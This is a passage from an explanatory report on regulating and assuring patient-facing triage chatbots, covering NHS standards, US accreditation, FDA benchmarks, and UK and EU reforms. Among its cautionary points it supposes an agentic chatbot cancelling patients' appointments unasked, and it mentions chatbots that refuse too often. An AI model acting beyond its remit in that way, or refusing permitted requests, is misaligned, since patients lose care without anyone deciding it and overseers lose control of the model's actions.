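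Part of the explanation may be legal. Oskrochi and colleagues call the standards legal requirements, but organisations only have a duty to "have regard" to the current versions, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Since July 2025 the law has included powers to set mandatory standards for NHS bodies, and since February 2026 those powers have also covered IT suppliers. NHS England expects future revisions of the two standards to be made under these powers.

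### The technology assessment criteria

English buyers also use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), a standard form that covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability, and usability and accessibility. The maker completes it for each version of the product, and the buyer checks it with help from suitable specialists. NHS England's *How Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) works* gives 24 February 2026 as the start date for the current form and 6 April as the deadline for buyers to retire the old one. The current form has 25% fewer questions. DTAC isn't a legal requirement, but a product without a completed form will be hard to sell to the NHS.

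The criteria apply to software designed to improve health or care, not to general-purpose software that people happen to use in healthcare. The clinic's chatbot therefore needs a form. If a receptionist pastes a patient's message into a general-purpose chatbot, that product probably never went through this process.

A small practice has no chief clinical information officer or security architect to check the form. It can rely partly on a larger NHS body that assesses the product for several practices, but each practice must still make sure the product is suitable. NHS England endorses no third-party certificate for the criteria but is exploring a certification scheme, according to its *Conduct a DTAC assessment*. The same page drops the old rule that the named clinical safety officer must have taken NHS England's training. This change saves suppliers some trouble but probably does not help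 a buyer judge an officer who has never assessed a language model.

### How well the standards fit a language model

The basic method also works well for chatbots. A clinician can list the ways a chatbot might miss an emergency, just as she would list the hazards of an electronic prescribing system, and dividing responsibility between maker and deployer suits a product whose safety depends on the local nurse line. The standards suit the way companies build and update chatbots less well. NHS England itself says they don't adequately address the new risks of AI, and that software development has moved from single large releases to frequent small changes.

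Under DCB0129, the manufacturer should reassess risk after a change, but a company that rents its foundation model may learn little about what changed inside it. In conventional software, an engineer can often show that an edit to the booking page doesn't affect the dose calculator, but nobody can yet show in the same way that a new model version doesn't affect the advice on chest pain. The company therefore has to rerun its emergency tests. A chatbot's safety case should name the exact model version, standing instructions and reference sources, and should expire when any of them changes.

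PHTI, a US organisation that evaluates health technology, heard a more permissive idea at a workshop in November 2025. Under what PHTI calls principles-based validation, a company would prove that its product follows a principle, such as safe adjustment of blood pressure medicine, and could then update the model without resubmitting everything. This could work where fixed code sets the dose and the model only explains it. It is less convincing for triage advice, where the model's judgement itself needs validating.

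NHS England held 11 focus groups in 2025 and then a public consultation, which ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026 according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The focus groups wanted the standards to stay mandatory, with lighter requirements for low-risk products and better coverage of AI. In the consultation, NHS England asked whether people who are not registered professionals should be able to become clinical safety officers, and whether certifying products or suppliers would help.

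The questionnaire's one direct question on AI was whether the implementation guidance should extend to AI-enabled technology. NHS England placed it outside the section that it expects to lead to changes in the standards themselves. Specific rules for chatbots may therefore be advisory, even if the revised standards become binding.

### Voluntary schemes in the United States and Britain

The United States has no equivalent pair of standards, and private bodies have begun to offer certificates instead. In June 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, partnered with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians. That September they issued joint guidance, which they describe as "initial" and "high-level". CHAI published detailed playbooks in May 2026, and the Joint Commission launched its Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification in June.

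The certification covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and staff training. It is for hospitals and health systems, so an independent primary care practice probably couldn't apply. It doesn't certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The fee depends on the applicant's type and size. Healthcare Dive reported that Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey became the first to pass, in July 2026, after a three-week process, and that many other CHAI members were preparing to apply. Hackensack Meridian has put chatbot assistants on its websites, and the certificate doesn't show how often any of them gives bad advice.

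The review checks how staff use AI tools as well as what the hospital's policies say. In Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026), Hackensack Meridian's chief digital officer, Joel Klein, described how the assessor chose one AI tool from the inventory and asked for its contract, evaluation data and risk rating. The assessor then asked staff whether they followed the tool, ignored it or had never heard of it. This could expose a hospital whose AI committee exists only on paper. For a patient chatbot, the assessor would also need to question patients, because they use the advice and staff do not.

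URAC, another nonprofit accreditor, accepts applications from both organisations that use AI and companies that develop it, so the clinic's software company could apply. It examines governance, defined uses, risk management and monitoring. URAC announced that eight organisations had passed by 4 September 2026, including pharmacy companies and TimelyCare, which offers virtual mental health care.

The British standard BS 30440, which the standards body BSI published in 2023, comes closest to a check on the product. It sets out what the maker of a healthcare AI product should be able to show at each stage, from the first idea to monitoring in use, in a form that an outside auditor can assess. It came out within a year of ChatGPT's release, so it offers little help with problems such as changes to a model that the maker rents from another company.

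| Scheme | Who checks what | Does the checker test the product? | Who pays | How many have passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTAC | The buyer checks the maker's form and documents | Not normally | Maker and buyer each bear their own costs | No central record |
| Joint Commission | Its assessors check a hospital or health system | No | The applicant | One by July 2026, with others preparing |
| URAC | Its reviewers check a user or developer of AI | No | The applicant | Eight by September 2026 |
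| BS 30440 | An auditor checks the maker's evidence for a product | Not normally | The maker | No public count seems to exist |

### The dispute over private assurance

The most familiar objection is that the organisation under review pays the reviewer, so an accreditor that fails many applicants may lose business to an easier one. A similar problem arises in England, where Safehand, a consultancy that supplies clinical safety officers to manufacturers, also publishes an "Assured Library" of products that have completed its own assurance process. DCB0129 allows manufacturers to hire outside help, and the resulting documents may be excellent, but a buyer shouldn't treat the listing as an independent review.

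Hospitals have long paid the bodies that accredit them, and defenders of this arrangement can fairly say that a nonprofit accreditor has reason to be strict because it must protect its reputation. Their case would be stronger if accreditors published how many applicants fail. When an accreditor announces eight successes, it is hard to tell how strict it was without knowing whether eight or 80 applied.

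Another complaint is that large companies help to write the rules. CHAI's roughly 3,000 members include technology companies as well as hospitals and patient advocates, and URAC's *Health Care AI* says that major technology companies sat on the advisory committee for its standards. These companies know how the systems fail, so excluding them would probably produce worse standards. But they also stand to gain from requirements that they already meet and small competitors can't afford. So far the schemes have required committees, policies and monitoring plans, which large firms can produce easily. They have not set a maximum rate of missed emergencies, a limit that a firm of any size might fail to meet.

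The most important objection for patients is that certification doesn't involve testing the advice. URAC markets its accreditation as helping organisations "ensure AI tools are safe, ethical, effective", but according to a notice on the same page, it "does not certify legal/regulatory compliance or AI system safety/effectiveness". A patient who sees the gold seal on a clinic's website is unlikely to have read that notice.

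URAC's chief executive, Griffin (2026), told state legislators in April that regulation sets the standard for safety and accreditation sets the standard for quality. This division is sensible where a regulator has examined the product. A US triage chatbot that relies on the FDA's enforcement discretion may have had no such examination, so it would be accredited for quality without anyone having applied the safety standard. Griffin also pointed out that state laws refer to accreditation. If states start to accept these certificates as proof of responsible AI, who wrote the criteria will matter much more.

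Checks on organisations are still useful. Healthcare Dive cited a survey in which only 27% of clinicians said they knew how their organisation was handling AI governance, and a hospital whose clinicians don't know this is unlikely to notice when a chatbot starts failing. In the clinic's safety case, a certificate could support the claim that the clinic follows the conditions of use, but not the claim that the chatbot recognises emergencies.

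An independent test of that claim would take less work than the debate suggests. The 100 practices could jointly hire doctors to write 300 emergency vignettes and keep them secret from the company. If three doctors spent 20 minutes each on every vignette, the writing would take 300 hours. Reading one reply to each vignette, at three minutes per reply, would take another 15, bringing the total to just over three hours per practice. The practices would choose and pay the testers, which removes the usual conflict of interest, and they could reuse the vignettes after a model update as long as the vignettes stayed secret.

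### What a buyer should ask to see

The National Academy of Medicine recommends validating AI on the local population with the software the organisation actually uses. Participants in the PHTI workshop disagreed about how far to insist on this, because a clinic with few resources might respond by offering patients nothing. A small practice can reasonably leave the large test to someone else, but it should still ask the company for:

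- The safety case report and hazard log for the version that will go live. If the report covers adults and the practice wants to offer the chatbot to parents of sick children, it doesn't support that use.
- The full test report, including the cases the chatbot got wrong, to check against the signs of a weak test listed earlier.
- Evidence of what patients did after reading the advice, or a plain admission that it has none.
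- The clinical safety officer's name, profession and employer, and an example of a release that the officer delayed or changed. The example is more informative than the signature.
- Every safeguard that the company expects the practice to provide, with the staff hours it needs.
- A contract term that requires notice and fresh test results before the model changes, and lets the practice switch the chatbot off if they don't arrive.
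- The scope of any certificate, including whether it covers the company or the product, and which version.

The practice can also test the chatbot on 20 emergencies based on its own past patients, with identifying details changed. If the chatbot misses 5% of such emergencies, the test has about a 64% chance of exposing at least one miss (1 − 0.95²⁰). If it misses a quarter of them, the chance is over 99%. Any miss gives the practice a specific case to raise with the company before patients rely on the chatbot, though 20 correct answers wouldn't show that it is safe.

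## Preparing for the device reviews that regulators are designing

When a practice tests a chatbot on 20 of its own emergency cases, many patients would expect a regulator to have done that work already. Regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union are redesigning their reviews of such products, and none has finished. The clinic's software company can't yet know exactly what each will require, but it knows enough to decide which evidence to start collecting.

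The US plans are the most detailed. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper, which grew out of two meetings of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts.

The first meeting, in November 2024, covered generative AI devices in general. Grace Cordovano, a patient advocate, told the panel that about 91% of patients in a recent survey wanted to know when AI was involved in decisions or messages about their care, according to MedTech Dive. The panel agreed that it may be important to tell them. Industry and doctors then disagreed about whether the FDA needed new tools. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, which lobbies for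 device makers, thought the agency's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated review pathways. The second meeting, in November 2025, covered mental health. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations* reports that experts at the meeting wanted the FDA to distinguish devices sold directly to consumers from those that a clinician prescribes and oversees.

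### Where the clinic's chatbot falls on the risk grid

The FDA is considering a grid that would rate the risk of each software function by what it does and how badly someone could be hurt by relying on a wrong output. The grid would sort what a function does into four levels, and different versions of the clinic's chatbot could fall into any of them.

| Activity | A version of the clinic's chatbot |
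|---|---|
| Gives information without directing anyone | Explains what an ECG measures |
| Directs action | Recommends one of four levels of care |
| Takes action under a clinician's supervision | Drafts a referral that a nurse approves |
| Takes action by itself | Sends the referral without asking anyone |

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA's examples for the second axis. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, as does advising on a change of insulin dose, even though the software only gives advice in both cases. Among actions taken without a clinician, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

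The clinic's chatbot therefore directs action with potentially severe consequences. A more modest label wouldn't help much. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA sees directiveness as a continuum. Advice becomes more directive as it gets more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make it less directive. The FDA would also judge a conversation by where it could realistically lead, so a chat that begins with general facts about indigestion and ends with "you can wait until Monday" counts as directing action.

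Two of the agency's open questions are directly relevant to triage. It asks whether functions for patients carry more risk than functions for professionals, because patients may be less able to tell when an answer is wrong. When software decides how urgently someone needs care, the agency also wants to count the harm from overestimating urgency as well as from underestimating it, so that a company couldn't reduce its risk rating by sending everybody to hospital.

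*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, with the activity axis standing in for the probability of harm, but the axis covers only part of that probability. How independently a function acts affects the chance that a wrong output will hurt someone before anyone catches it (P2 in the hazard log), but not how often the output is wrong. A chatbot that misses 1% of emergencies would have the same place on the grid as one that misses 10%, whether they served one practice or 100. Regulators can reasonably use the grid to decide how much evidence to demand, but they need that evidence to judge whether the product is acceptably safe.

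### Benchmarks and clinical confirmation

The FDA's main idea for reviewing devices before release is a competency-based assessment. It would start with a large set of non-clinical tests, called benchmarks, and then check performance under more realistic conditions. The maker would have to test the finished product as patients will use it and could not rely on the foundation model's scores alone.

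Innolitics lists ten elements that a benchmark could cover, depending on the product. Several would have caught faults described earlier. One measures how quickly the software escalates as a case unfolds and whether it avoids offering too much reassurance. Another repeats the same case in different wording, with the facts in a different order, and in long conversations. Others cover follow-up questions, dosing arithmetic, and performance across dialects and levels of literacy. A chatbot can also fail by refusing too often.

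The clinic's company could already submit some of this. Its 300 emergency vignettes, each run ten times, would address escalation and repeatability. But it would have no results for Spanish speakers and few for conversations in which the crucial symptom comes up in the fifth message.

The company would have to set its scoring rules and pass mark before testing, and the graders would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer. The FDA says the same would apply to a language model used as a grader. That seems to rule out the common practice of having a model grade a product built on a closely related model. The agency is also considering whether outside organisations could run the tests and hold the test cases. A shared test would let reviewers compare products directly, provided the cases stayed secret. The FDA lists contamination, where a model has already been exposed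 to the test, among the problems with public benchmarks.

Clinical confirmation could take five forms, in roughly increasing order of rigour.

| Method | For the clinic's chatbot | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run it on messages that patients have already sent | How patients would answer its questions |
| Shadow deployment | Let it process live cases while a nurse gives the actual advice | What patients do with its advice |
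| Standardised patients | Have trained actors describe symptoms | Real patients' confusion and fear |
| Clinician adjudication | Have doctors judge its advice in real cases | Whether patients understood and followed it |
| Prospective study | Follow patients who use it | Rare failures, unless the study is very large |

The FDA says a prospective study might not be necessary for every device. That is sensible for software used by clinicians, but the clinic's chatbot is close to the worst case for skipping one. None of the first four methods would reliably have exposed the gap that the Oxford-led study found between models working alone and people using them. Testing with actors comes closest, but an actor who has rehearsed the symptoms is less likely than a patient to leave one out.

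A benchmark also needs a pass mark. For open-ended answers, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice". Suppose five nurses on a phone line take equal numbers of calls and miss 0.5%, 0.8%, 1%, 3% and 8% of emergencies. The median nurse misses 1%, but the average across the line is about 2.7%. A chatbot that misses 2% would fail the median test even though it would miss fewer emergencies than the line does now. DHInsights adds that it's unclear how an average-clinician standard would fit with legal accountability for harm.

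Lenz, who advises device companies, thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. She also points out that acceptance criteria normally come from a specification of what the product has to do, and that the FDA doesn't discuss how to write one for software whose outputs vary. The clinic's company could start from its hazard log, by turning "advice less urgent than an emergency needs" into a numerical requirement.

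### How far the comparison with licensing a doctor holds

The FDA modelled this approach on medical careers and would evaluate devices much as the profession evaluates physicians, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Doctors pass examinations, practise under supervision and face further checks throughout their careers, but they are not tested on every patient they might meet. A chatbot likewise cannot be tested on every message it might receive. The agency cites several recent academic proposals for this kind of assessment, including a licensure framework for medical AI by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel.

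The sequence is a good one, and the Boston study of AMIE has already shown that supervised practice is feasible for a chatbot. A chatbot is easier to examine than a doctor in one respect, because a company can test it on 300 emergencies ten times each in an afternoon without fatigue or memory of earlier attempts affecting the results.

Examiners can test a doctor on a small sample of medicine because human competence is fairly consistent. A doctor who correctly names diabetic ketoacidosis will nearly always send the patient to hospital. But ChatGPT Health sometimes named it and still advised waiting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's advice on an asthma case changed with the answer format. An exam that assumes skills generalise would miss these inconsistencies, so a chatbot's exam needs far more cases and far more variety in how it presents them.

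An undetected weakness does more harm when a chatbot is widely used. If a family doctor sees 5,000 patients a year, the 1.2 million conversations a year at the company's 100 practices equal the work of 240 doctors. The chatbot has the same weakness at every practice, whereas those doctors would each have different weaknesses, and a patient whom one of them misjudged might see another the next day.

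A licence also belongs to a person who stays much the same from week to week, while a new model version is more like a different doctor practising under the old licence. A licensing board can question a doctor about a bad decision and suspend them if the answer is poor, whereas with a chatbot the company has to answer the questions.

Device authorisation covers a stated use, so its closest human equivalent is probably a hospital's decision to let a particular surgeon perform a particular operation. A medical licence is much broader, and relies on doctors to recognise when a case is beyond their ability. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to the word "competency" because it suggests human-like general ability, and asked the FDA to assess specific tasks, such as gathering information and recognising when a case needs escalation. The Chamber has an interest in narrower tests, but it is right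 on this point, because evidence that a chatbot can explain cholesterol results doesn't show that it can triage chest pain.

### Accepting more uncertainty before release

In its most consequential proposal, the FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it more heavily afterwards. Monitoring could include rerunning the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for gradual changes in performance. The agency asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring, but recognises that somebody would have to evaluate those systems too.

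Innolitics strongly supports this trade. It argues that a study before release tests one model version at one moment and can bankrupt a small company before it has any income, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. Both points have merit. Innolitics also sells its services to companies seeking FDA clearance. Its author has lobbied for the trade since the 2024 committee meeting, when he suggested running automated tests every night to catch any drift in performance as it happens.

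Learning after release exposes patients to the chatbot's errors, and the number affected depends mostly on how fast the company expands. Suppose the company releases its chatbot without knowing that it under-triages 5% of emergencies. If the company starts with five practices, they will have 5,000 conversations in the first month, including 100 emergencies, and the chatbot will miss about five. The chance of at least one miss is over 99% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), so the company should discover the problem quickly. If it starts with all 100 practices, the chatbot will miss about 100 emergencies in the same month, and the company will learn little more than it would have from five practices.

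Both versions depend on finding out what happened to the patients. Five missed emergencies among 5,000 conversations are easy to overlook unless someone checks hospital records. A regulator that accepts weaker evidence before release should therefore require a small first stage and a working method of follow-up, because a promise to monitor offers little protection without them.

The FDA may be unwilling to rely on data collected after release. Its existing guidance already allows such data to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but Lenz writes that the agency has been reluctant to use that option in practice.

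### Rented models and software that acts

The clinic's company doesn't know how the developer trained the foundation model, so it can't tell the FDA. The FDA already runs a master file programme, which lets a supplier give the agency confidential information about a component. Several device makers can then refer to that information without seeing it. The discussion paper proposes letting foundation model developers use the programme voluntarily. According to Hall Render, a file might cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different groups of patients, and commitments to give notice of updates.

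The file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and the company would still have to prove its own product is safe, but a reviewer could learn of a weakness that the company was never told about. The file would be voluntary, however, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make such a file useful. A few small medical customers may not justify the effort for a large developer. Customers could make the file a condition of buying, but the clinic's company has little bargaining power.

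Makers can ask the FDA to approve some future updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes and how the maker will test them. A company can include its own planned edits to the chatbot's instructions in such a plan, but not a new model that its supplier hasn't built yet. The FDA suggests using the original benchmark as the baseline for testing the changed product. For other changes, the options range from keeping internal records to seeking authorisation first. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency also wants views on how to divide monitoring duties between makers, clinicians, hospitals and others.

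Agentic systems, which plan and carry out a series of steps and can use other software, get a separate set of questions. Many would fall outside device law, such as those that only arrange transport or send reminders. One that controls a medical device or takes clinically significant action could fall inside it, and the benchmark would then test whether it detects when a tool fails and whether it checks with a human before doing something irreversible. If the clinic's chatbot began cancelling routine appointments it classed as unnecessary, it would be taking action as well as giving advice, and a patient might not find out until the appointment was lost.

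### What the discussion paper leaves open

The FDA states explicitly that this document is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and sets no expectations for future submissions. It doesn't specify which chatbots are devices. Covington points out that it also doesn't link regions of the grid to existing device classes or to an amount of testing. A company that can place its chatbot on the grid therefore still doesn't know whether to test it on 50 vignettes or 5,000.

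The agency also doesn't say whether it has the legal power to do all this. Lenz thinks the ideas for development and premarket review fit within existing processes, while those for monitoring may need new authority. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and foresee confusion between regulators. Their concern is understandable, because states license the practice of medicine and the FDA regulates products. A state board might consider a chatbot to be practising without a licence even if it had passed a federal competency exam.

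Formal policy could be months or years away. After the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, key guidance took years, though the agency approved the first change control plans as early as 2020. Covington's comparison suggests watching individual clearances as well as guidance. The UpDoc medication product's clearance, which Innolitics dates to 23 December 2025, is a useful example. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational front end with a fixed protocol inside. That design may explain how the health department could later say that the FDA had authorised no generative AI device. The clinic's company could take a similar route, letting the model talk to the patient while reviewed rules choose the level of care.

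### What the comments asked for

The comment period closed on 19 October. The FDA received more than 500 comments, and their advice differed widely, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*.

Groups representing doctors and hospitals pressed for makers to be responsible for safety and performance. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports their argument that the companies that build these tools are best placed to evaluate them. This is plainly true of the model's answers but less true of local conditions, since only the clinic knows details such as whether its phone is staffed at lunchtime. Who should pay when a patient is harmed is a separate question. Few commenters would oppose the call from the AMA, the largest association of American physicians, for risk-based oversight that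 protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

The Chamber's comment is the most useful guide to industry's objections. The Chamber supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could otherwise place similar products differently. It also warns against sharp boundaries, because companies would be encouraged to design around them if a small change in a product's description brought a much heavier burden. It doesn't want the grid to decide a device's class.

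The Chamber argues that the FDA shouldn't presume a function is riskier simply because a patient uses it. In its view, the risk depends on whether anything stands between a wrong output and a clinical decision. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a later appointment with one that tells a patient to change a dose immediately. This is a good test, and the clinic's chatbot does badly on it, because a patient who reads "manage this at home" stays at home without any qualified person having seen the advice.

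*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients also commented. Patients and companies had already disagreed in an earlier FDA consultation on the real-world performance of AI devices, which closed in December 2025 and drew more than 100 comments. According to MedTech Dive, patients called for stronger reporting after release, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do that reporting, and device companies asked the agency to rely on its existing rules. This disagreement matters for the proposed trade because industry may welcome lighter review before release while resisting universal duties afterwards. If companies get the lighter review and avoid the duties, patients will have less protection.

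### Britain's commission and the government's response

British reformers, by contrast, are asking how to add scrutiny, because makers of symptom software can often declare their own products to be in Class I. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published on 10 September, sets out the recommendations of an independent commission chaired by a hospital doctor and a general practitioner. The commission drew on public dialogues, large surveys and a call for evidence. Its chairs write that people assumed the health service would use AI and mostly discussed how it should.

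On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations and announced its first priorities and next steps (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026). Ministers still have to amend regulations from 2002 to change the definition of a device or the classification rules. Parliament gave them the power to do so in 2021, so most of the recommendations shouldn't need a new Act. The table shows the recommendations that matter most for the clinic's chatbot, with a judgement of what each would require.

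| Recommendation | Likely effect on the clinic's chatbot | Does it need new regulations? |
|---|---|---|
| A clearer definition of a medical device | Makes it harder to sell triage as "general information" | Yes, though guidance can help sooner |
| Reform of self-declared Class I | An outside body may have to examine it before sale | Yes |
| Staged authorisation | Limited release first, with wider use depending on results | Probably, if it replaces part of the current process |
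| Regulatory sandboxes | A chance to test difficult questions with the regulator | Not for advice and testing, but yes for waiving a rule |
| Fines | A penalty that is easier to use than a prosecution | Probably |
| Shared responsibility | Clearer duties for the company, the practice and the NHS | Partly, since contracts and NHS standards can do some of it |

Reform of Class I would make the largest difference, but it also calls for the most patience. The government said in 2022 that it intended to move much medical software into higher classes, but the 2002 rules still apply. The clinic's company would be unwise to assume that it can keep declaring its own compliance, or to give investors a date when that will end.

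Staged authorisation is close to the five-practice release described above, with the regulator deciding when the company may expand. If it works well, it could give a small company income from a few practices while it collects evidence that vignette tests cannot provide. Deciding in advance what result would stop the expansion is difficult. A company with 95 practices waiting for the product and a regulator under pressure to support innovation will both be inclined to attribute two missed emergencies to chance.

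The best-known British sandbox is the AI Airlock, which the MHRA opened in 2024. Companies work with the regulator, approved bodies and the NHS to address problems, and the findings are meant to improve the rules for everyone. Its first group included SmartGuideline, which uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions from national guidelines. A chatbot for patients would raise harder questions, particularly about what patients do with the answers. A sandbox takes only a handful of products at a time, and taking part doesn't mean a product is approved.

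### Europe's AI Act and the reform of device law

In the EU, the AI Act adds a second set of duties to those in device law. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess it. The clinic's chatbot would probably be in Class IIb because of its claim about emergency care, which would make it high-risk. A Class I product wouldn't count as high-risk by this route.

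The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, design the product so that people can oversee it, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Device makers already do much of this, and the notified body checks these requirements and the device requirements in one assessment. The human oversight requirement suits the clinic's chatbot least, because the only person present is the patient, who asked for advice because they didn't know the answer and so can't oversee it. A practice that uses the chatbot must follow the instructions, monitor how the system works and keep any logs that the practice controls for at least six months.

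Amendments agreed in 2026 delayed these duties for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The duties apply sooner, from 2 December 2027, to a separate list of high-risk uses that doesn't depend on device class. That list includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", which could cover a chatbot that promises to tell people whether they need emergency care, although legislators probably had ambulance services and emergency departments in mind. The company should therefore plan for the December 2027 date or get a firm legal opinion that it doesn't apply.

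Products already on sale when the duties begin must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption will help chatbots less than most devices, because a company that replaces its foundation model every year would find it hard to argue that the design had not changed significantly.

In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed changes to device law itself. They would relax the classification of some software and stop the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices, leaving the Commission to add AI rules through device law where needed. Parliament and the member states must agree before the changes take effect. Supporters can fairly argue that two overlapping rulebooks cost small companies a great deal and add little safety. The risk is that the existing duties are removed before their replacements are written. If both the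 British and EU reforms go ahead, Britain will increase scrutiny of lower-risk software while the EU reduces it, which may bring the two systems closer together.

### How much to show before release and how much afterwards

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| US now | Nothing if the FDA chooses not to enforce, otherwise usually De Novo or 510(k) | Mostly general device duties, with any special controls |
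| US discussion paper | Benchmarks and clinical confirmation, scaled to risk, with some uncertainty allowed | Repeat benchmarks, clinician review and checks for drift |
| EU | Clinical evidence and a notified body's certificate, plus AI Act duties from 2027 or 2028 | Monitoring, updated evaluations and incident reports |
| Great Britain now | Often the maker's own declaration | Monitoring and incident reports |
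| British plans | More outside scrutiny of some software, possibly in stages | Wider use dependent on results, with fines for breaches |

The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, the class of models behind most chatbots, recommends both approval and later audits. Governments would assign an agency to assess and approve these models for use in health care, and independent auditors would examine them after large-scale release, with results published for different groups of users. The guidance has no legal force, and many countries lack an agency that could carry it out.

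Whether a triage chatbot's maker must provide evidence before or after release should depend on how much time and money the evidence takes to obtain, and who is at risk in the meantime. Testing 300 different emergencies takes a few hundred hours of doctors' time and puts nobody at risk, so regulators have no good reason to let a company leave it until after release. The same is true of a study in which people act out scenarios, which costs a few thousand pounds. But measuring whether the chatbot changes the number of real patients who miss emergency care requires about 57,000 patients in each group, and no small company can do that before it has customers. A regulator that demanded it in advance would in effect ban the product, or leave the market to companies that could disclaim a medical purpose.

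The clinic's company can therefore prepare for all three systems at once. It should complete the vignette tests and the scenario study on the exact version it plans to sell, have outside doctors grade the results, and keep the full record, including failures. It should then write down how many practices will use the chatbot first, how it will learn what happened to their patients, and how many missed emergencies would make it stop.

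## Meeting professional duties when clinicians and clinics use chatbots

Even if a regulator authorised the clinic's chatbot, the doctors and nurses at the practice would still answer to their own licensing bodies for how they used it. Those bodies have mostly applied existing duties to AI instead of writing new ones. This works fairly well when a doctor consults a chatbot herself, but it leaves large gaps when a chatbot advises patients and no clinician reads the conversation.

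### Which standards are binding

The General Medical Council (GMC) regulates doctors in the United Kingdom. Its *Good medical practice* sets binding standards, and a doctor who seriously breaches them can lose their registration. The GMC's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* explains how those standards apply to AI. Doctors are responsible for the decisions they make using AI and have to work within the limits of their competence. They must also report incidents in which a medical device, including software, put someone at risk or could have done so.

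Regulators have had little chance to apply these duties. The GMC received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026, according to HSJ (2026), a magazine for health service managers. The GMC closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated the other two, one of which was still open in July.

In the United States, each state's medical board can discipline the doctors it licenses. The boards' national body, the Federation of State Medical Boards, published its advice in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). The advice is not binding, but doctors have good reason to take it seriously because, according to the legal commentary site JD Supra, the federation represents 71 boards with authority over physicians.

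The Australian regulator Ahpra works with a national board for each profession. Its AI principles apply obligations already in the boards' codes of conduct to AI, according to the Nursing and Midwifery Board of Australia's *Applying your code of conduct to evolving technologies* (2024). Tribunals can use those codes as evidence of proper conduct. The *AI clinical use guide* (2025), from the separate Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, gives practical advice on what clinicians should do before, during and after their use of an AI tool.

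The American Medical Association (AMA) and the World Medical Association (WMA) can't take away anyone's licence. In June 2026, the AMA's delegates adopted policies under which AI assists but doesn't decide by itself (*AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*). The WMA, a federation of national medical associations, published the strictest text, the *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025).

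| Body | Force | Telling patients | Final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMC | Binding standards, with advice on applying them to AI | Discuss the technology, its uncertainties and the alternatives | Doctors answer for their own decisions |
| Federation of State Medical Boards | Advice, from a body whose members can discipline doctors | Disclose when and how AI plays a part, and get consent first | Physicians must apply judgement to every output |
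| Ahpra and the national boards | Guidance on binding codes | Be transparent and obtain informed consent | The practitioner stays accountable |
| AMA | Policy of a membership association | Be transparent | Physicians oversee the AI |
| WMA | Statement by a federation of associations | Inform patients where possible, and let them refuse AI where feasible | A licensed physician reviews every output before it affects care |

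### When a clinician consults a chatbot

Pulse Today reported an earlier survey that found a fifth of British GPs already used AI in clinical practice, with ChatGPT the most popular tool. A doctor might, for example, ask a chatbot which antibiotic suits a pregnant patient with a urine infection and a penicillin allergy.

A clinician's first duty is to know enough about the tool. The Federation of State Medical Boards expects physicians to know about its design and training data. This is unrealistic for a commercial language model, because even the companies that build products on it usually can't see that data. A more achievable standard is to know what the product is for, whether it searches current sources, which version she is using and how it tends to fail.

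The doctor then has to check the answer. The federation accepts that nobody may be able to trace how a model reached a recommendation, but it still expects her to interpret the output reasonably and explain why following it meets the standard of care. Asking the chatbot to explain its answer isn't enough, because it produces the explanation in the same way as the answer. She should open the prescribing guideline and rely on that.

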